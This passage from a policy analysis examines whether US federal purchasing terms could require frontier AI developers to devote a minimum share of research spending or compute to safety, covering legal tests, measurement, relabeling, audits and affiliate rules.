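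The best argument for treating a research share as a purchasing matter is that neglecting safety research could lead to worse models. If it does, a president can describe a minimum share as protection against defective goods. Courts that follow *Kahn* would probably accept that as a reasonable explanation.

However, the connection holds only if the extra money produces useful findings, the developer applies them, and the improvement matters in government work. In *Liberty Mutual*, the court found a similar chain of steps too long, although the insurer in that case had no federal contract.

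Agencies would also receive only a small part of the benefit. If they account for 1 percent of the developer's sales, nearly all the protection goes to other customers and the public. That is a good reason to want the research, but it makes the term look more like regulation than purchasing. If the developer lost 50 cents for each dollar the 10 percent minimum moved to safety research, the minimum would cost it $350 million a year. If the developer recovered a tenth of that from agencies, they would pay $35 million more, and the order would save money only if the extra research prevented losses greater than that.

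One objection is that the agency can test the model instead and leave the budget to the developer. A test measures something the agency cares about, while the share spent on safety is only an input. The hypothetical developer's 3 percent comes to $300 million. A rival that spends 10 percent of a $100 million budget puts only $10 million into safety, yet it would be eligible and the larger developer would not.

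Outside experts can also examine a research program without setting its budget. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR assessed Anthropic's claims using a private version of the report and other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A safety share of 3 or 10 percent would not have revealed that possibility.

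Testing is also limited because evaluators mostly find the problems they know to look for and cannot test a version that does not exist yet. In other fields, agencies already check more than the finished product. For complex or critical items, the codified FAR lets them require a quality-management system, because inspecting the finished item may not be enough. But these systems govern how a company makes the item, not how it divides its research budget.

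The reply is convincing against a fixed percentage, because an agency worried about future versions can ask for access, test results and paid research before it asks for control of the budget. It is less convincing against the scoring term, because a buyer can reasonably treat a developer's research effort as one sign of how dependable its next model will be, as long as better evidence counts for more.

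### How the terms fare under purchasing law

An agency could use the paid-work term now. The term needs no presidential order, so the nexus test does not apply, and an agency can easily explain why it needs research on a model it uses. The main complication with commercial buying is that a ready-made subscription does not include custom research. The agency might put the research in a separate contract or, if it has the authority, in an "other transaction" agreement. For oversight, it could copy GSA's AI clause. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says the clause requires contractors to report a material violation within 72 hours and document how they checked their subcontractors.

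The eligibility term does badly on most of the questions courts have asked about presidential orders. It governs the company rather than the contracted work, and no earlier order resembles it closely. At the Department of War, it might conflict with the statute that protects contractors' choice of research. The explanation of how it would save the government money is at least plausible.

The minimum-needs rule is a separate obstacle. An agency head can limit competition after finding that doing so is "necessary in the public interest", one of the exceptions the Congressional Research Service lists. But the FAR requires that finding for each purchase, so the exception is a poor basis for a general rule.

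The 10 percent share would also need a justification. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) cites a call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI once promised 20 percent of its computing power to safety research. Neither figure came from a study of what federal agencies need, and 10 percent has no better support, so it would be open to the objection that the Ninth Circuit raised to the $15 wage.

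The scoring term restricts competition less, because every developer can still bid. The agency would have to list the factor in the solicitation and be ready to defend its relevance in a protest. The term would not need a new FAR clause, which is an advantage while the FAR Council is removing clauses that no statute or order requires. But if each agency wrote its own definition, a developer might have to certify a safety research share of 4 percent to one agency and 9 percent to another for the same research.

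### What developers disclose

Anthropic has published the closest figure to a safety share. It estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. No other frontier developer appears to publish a comparable figure.

One week is a short sample, and a company that knew which week would count could schedule its safety experiments for that week. The figure may also understate the effort spent on safety. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators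 from several outside organizations to monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

OpenAI's experience shows how a promised percentage can go unmet. In July 2023 it pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people, and formed a "superalignment" team to do the work. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Fortune (2024), citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI never kept the promise and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total never came close to 20 percent. Tech Brew, summarizing a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

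In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators then asked OpenAI whether it would honor the commitment and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research. OpenAI answered that it was keeping its promise to put 20 percent of its computing resources toward safety-related research over multiple years. According to NDTV, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the commitment covered "safety efforts across the entire company". On that reading, work by any team could count, including work OpenAI would have done anyway.

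The original wording would have been hard to enforce even in a contract, because it is difficult to call a promise with a four-year deadline broken after ten months. The phrase "secured to date" also fixed the amount while the company kept growing. If a developer's computing power triples every year, 20 percent of what it has today will be less than 7 percent of its total in one year and about 2 percent in two. The eligibility term therefore uses a share of each year's costs, requires an annual certificate, and defines the research by its purpose instead of by the team that does it.

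### What to count

Computing power is the easiest resource to verify. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips leave usage records, and a data center's capacity is hard to hide. But many safety projects need people more than chips, so requiring a minimum share of computing power could push a developer to run large, wasteful experiments instead of hiring the researchers it needs.

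Counting staff has the opposite weakness, because AI systems now do part of the research. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, 30 of them in safety. If AI agents let it cut the other 970 to 270 without reducing the amount of other research, the safety share rises from 3 to 10 percent, even though the developer does no more safety research than before.

That shift has already begun. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). A floor could in principle count this automated labor, but the method for measuring it is new. According to IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude models rate how far AI had automated them. A developer would be unwise to sign a legal certificate based on its own model's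 ratings.

All of these can be added up in dollars, since a company pays salaries for people and buys computing power for both experiments and AI agents. The draft terms therefore count costs. However, developers lack the accounts needed to do this, because even the IR&D rules do not sort research by purpose.

Even honest accounts would depend on what the developer charged its own projects for chips. If it charged safety projects $4 an hour for old chips that rent for $1, it could quadruple their reported computing costs without running another experiment. Charging market rates for the chips reduces that problem.

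The total from which a safety share is calculated matters as much as the unit in which it is measured. In the baseline of Gan's economic model, a laboratory puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Its safety share is 5 percent of all computing power but about 9 percent of research computing. For this laboratory, a contract requiring 10 percent of all computing power to go to safety would require roughly twice as much safety work as one requiring 10 percent of research computing.

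Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year at its third-quarter 2026 pace. If half of that went to research, which is only an assumption, raising the safety share of research computing from 6 to 10 percent would move about $800 million a year to safety research.

A developer would not have to take all the computing power for safety from capability research. It could also use a little less to serve customers, which in Gan's model leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. His scenario assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at the start. Moving computing power from customers to safety, especially early on, lowers that chance to 51 percent, within one point of the result from the best rule he tested that also slows capability research. These numbers depend on the scenario's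 assumptions and are not forecasts. They do suggest that a floor need not make a developer fall behind its rivals, though its customers would lose some service.

### Relabeling and the audit

A developer below the minimum could reach it most easily by relabeling work it already does. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company puts 64 percent of its computing power into capability research, 4 percent into other research, and 4 percent into classifiers that watch for misuse by customers. If only the other research counts as safety, its share of research computing is about 6 percent. Counting the classifiers as safety research too raises the share to 11 percent, so the company meets a 10 percent minimum without doing anything new.

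That choice is becoming more important. OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing needs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If a 20 percent overhead applied to all of a developer's research computing and counted as safety research, it alone would make up about 17 percent of the new total. A floor that counted monitoring would therefore do little for safety research. Monitoring may well prevent more harm than another research paper, but an agency could require it separately.

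Projects that serve both safety and capabilities, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, are harder to classify. Dean and Larsen would treat computing as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also helps safety. The draft definition does the same, because a looser rule would let a developer count much of its product work as safety research. But under the strict rule, the developer gets no credit for some of the most useful safety research and has a reason to prefer projects with no commercial value.

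To verify compliance, Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every computing job with its owner, chips, time and data. People and AI classifiers would sort the jobs, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capability work. A third-party auditor would then check the published information. Dean and Larsen also want companies to report through a channel that carries penalties for false statements, which a federal contract would provide.

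They doubt that this basic method would withstand companies determined to cheat, but estimate that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. That may be accurate enough to verify a slowdown, which is their purpose, because capability research takes up most of a laboratory's computing power. A safety floor depends on a much smaller share. If the error amounted to 6 percent of all computing power, it would exceed the 4 percent used for safety-type research in their example. An auditor could probably distinguish a 2 percent share from a 15 percent share, but not 9 percent from 10 percent. An agency should therefore respond to a narrow miss with a correction plan and reserve exclusion for large gaps.

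The auditor would also see valuable secrets. Anthropic's arrangement with METR offers a workable compromise. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published review, but METR could disclose the removal and whether the missing material significantly affected the findings. A federal contract would need to give the agency the right to see the full review.

### Google's two companies

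Google sells to US agencies through Google Public Sector, a subsidiary it set up in 2022, while Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models. Suppose Google Public Sector spent $50 million a year on research to adapt products for agencies, including $5 million on safety. If the eligibility term covered only the bidder, the safety share would be 10 percent, whatever Google DeepMind spent.

Section 889's ban on using Chinese equipment has this gap, and the codified FAR also normally treats affiliates as separate companies when a contracting officer decides whether a bidder is fit for a contract. The Labor Department's single-entity test would probably have treated the two Google companies as one, since they have a common owner and depend on the same models. But a test based on ownership could also cover the rest of Alphabet, including its self-driving cars. Alphabet might then argue that its collision-avoidance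 research is AI safety research, and meet the floor with work unrelated to Gemini.

The draft term therefore includes an affiliate only if its research contributes to the offered model or its successors. This would include Google DeepMind, along with any new affiliate that developed training methods and licensed them to Google DeepMind. It would usually exclude the car company.

Google could still pay an independent laboratory to run capability experiments on the laboratory's computers. Dean and Larsen list outside computing among the loopholes that worry them most, and recommend that companies state explicitly that they are not using it. A fuller draft would count research the group buys as the group's own, including safety research it buys from universities. A joint venture in which Google held 49 percent might still fall outside the clause, because Google would not control it.

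Google Public Sector also cannot make its parent disclose its financial records. If it certified a false figure that Google DeepMind had supplied, it could say it had honestly relied on that figure, which might be a good defense under the False Claims Act. The eligibility term therefore requires an officer of the parent company to sign. Alphabet could refuse, which would make Google Public Sector ineligible. This avoids the difficulty in *Liberty Mutual*, where the government was imposing a duty on a company that had never agreed to it.

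### By order or by statute

A president could impose the eligibility term by executive order much faster than Congress could, as the 2026 clause on diversity programs showed. But a developer that expected the next president to revoke the order might sign short contracts with outside researchers instead of building a permanent team.

A statute would remove the hardest legal questions, those under the Procurement Act and the minimum-needs rule. Congress could also settle how the floor fits with the existing statute that protects defense contractors' research choices, require common accounts, and give auditors access to affiliates. But the First Amendment problem from *Alliance for Open Society* would remain, and the share would be no easier to measure.

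Congress could instead amend the Procurement Act to give the President clearer and broader power over contractors, an option the Congressional Research Service raised in 2012. A president could then adjust the percentage as the technology changed. The authority would be secure, but a later president could still revoke the floor as easily as now, and could use the broader power to impose different conditions.

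If Congress had the votes to set a minimum safety research share in purchasing law, it might also have the votes to regulate all frontier developers directly, including those that sell little to the government. Using purchasing law would make sense mainly as a compromise with members who oppose licensing. Those members might accept a minimum more readily if Congress required two years of audited disclosure before setting it. So far, one company has published its share for one week, which is too little to show whether a 10 percent minimum would be demanding or trivial.
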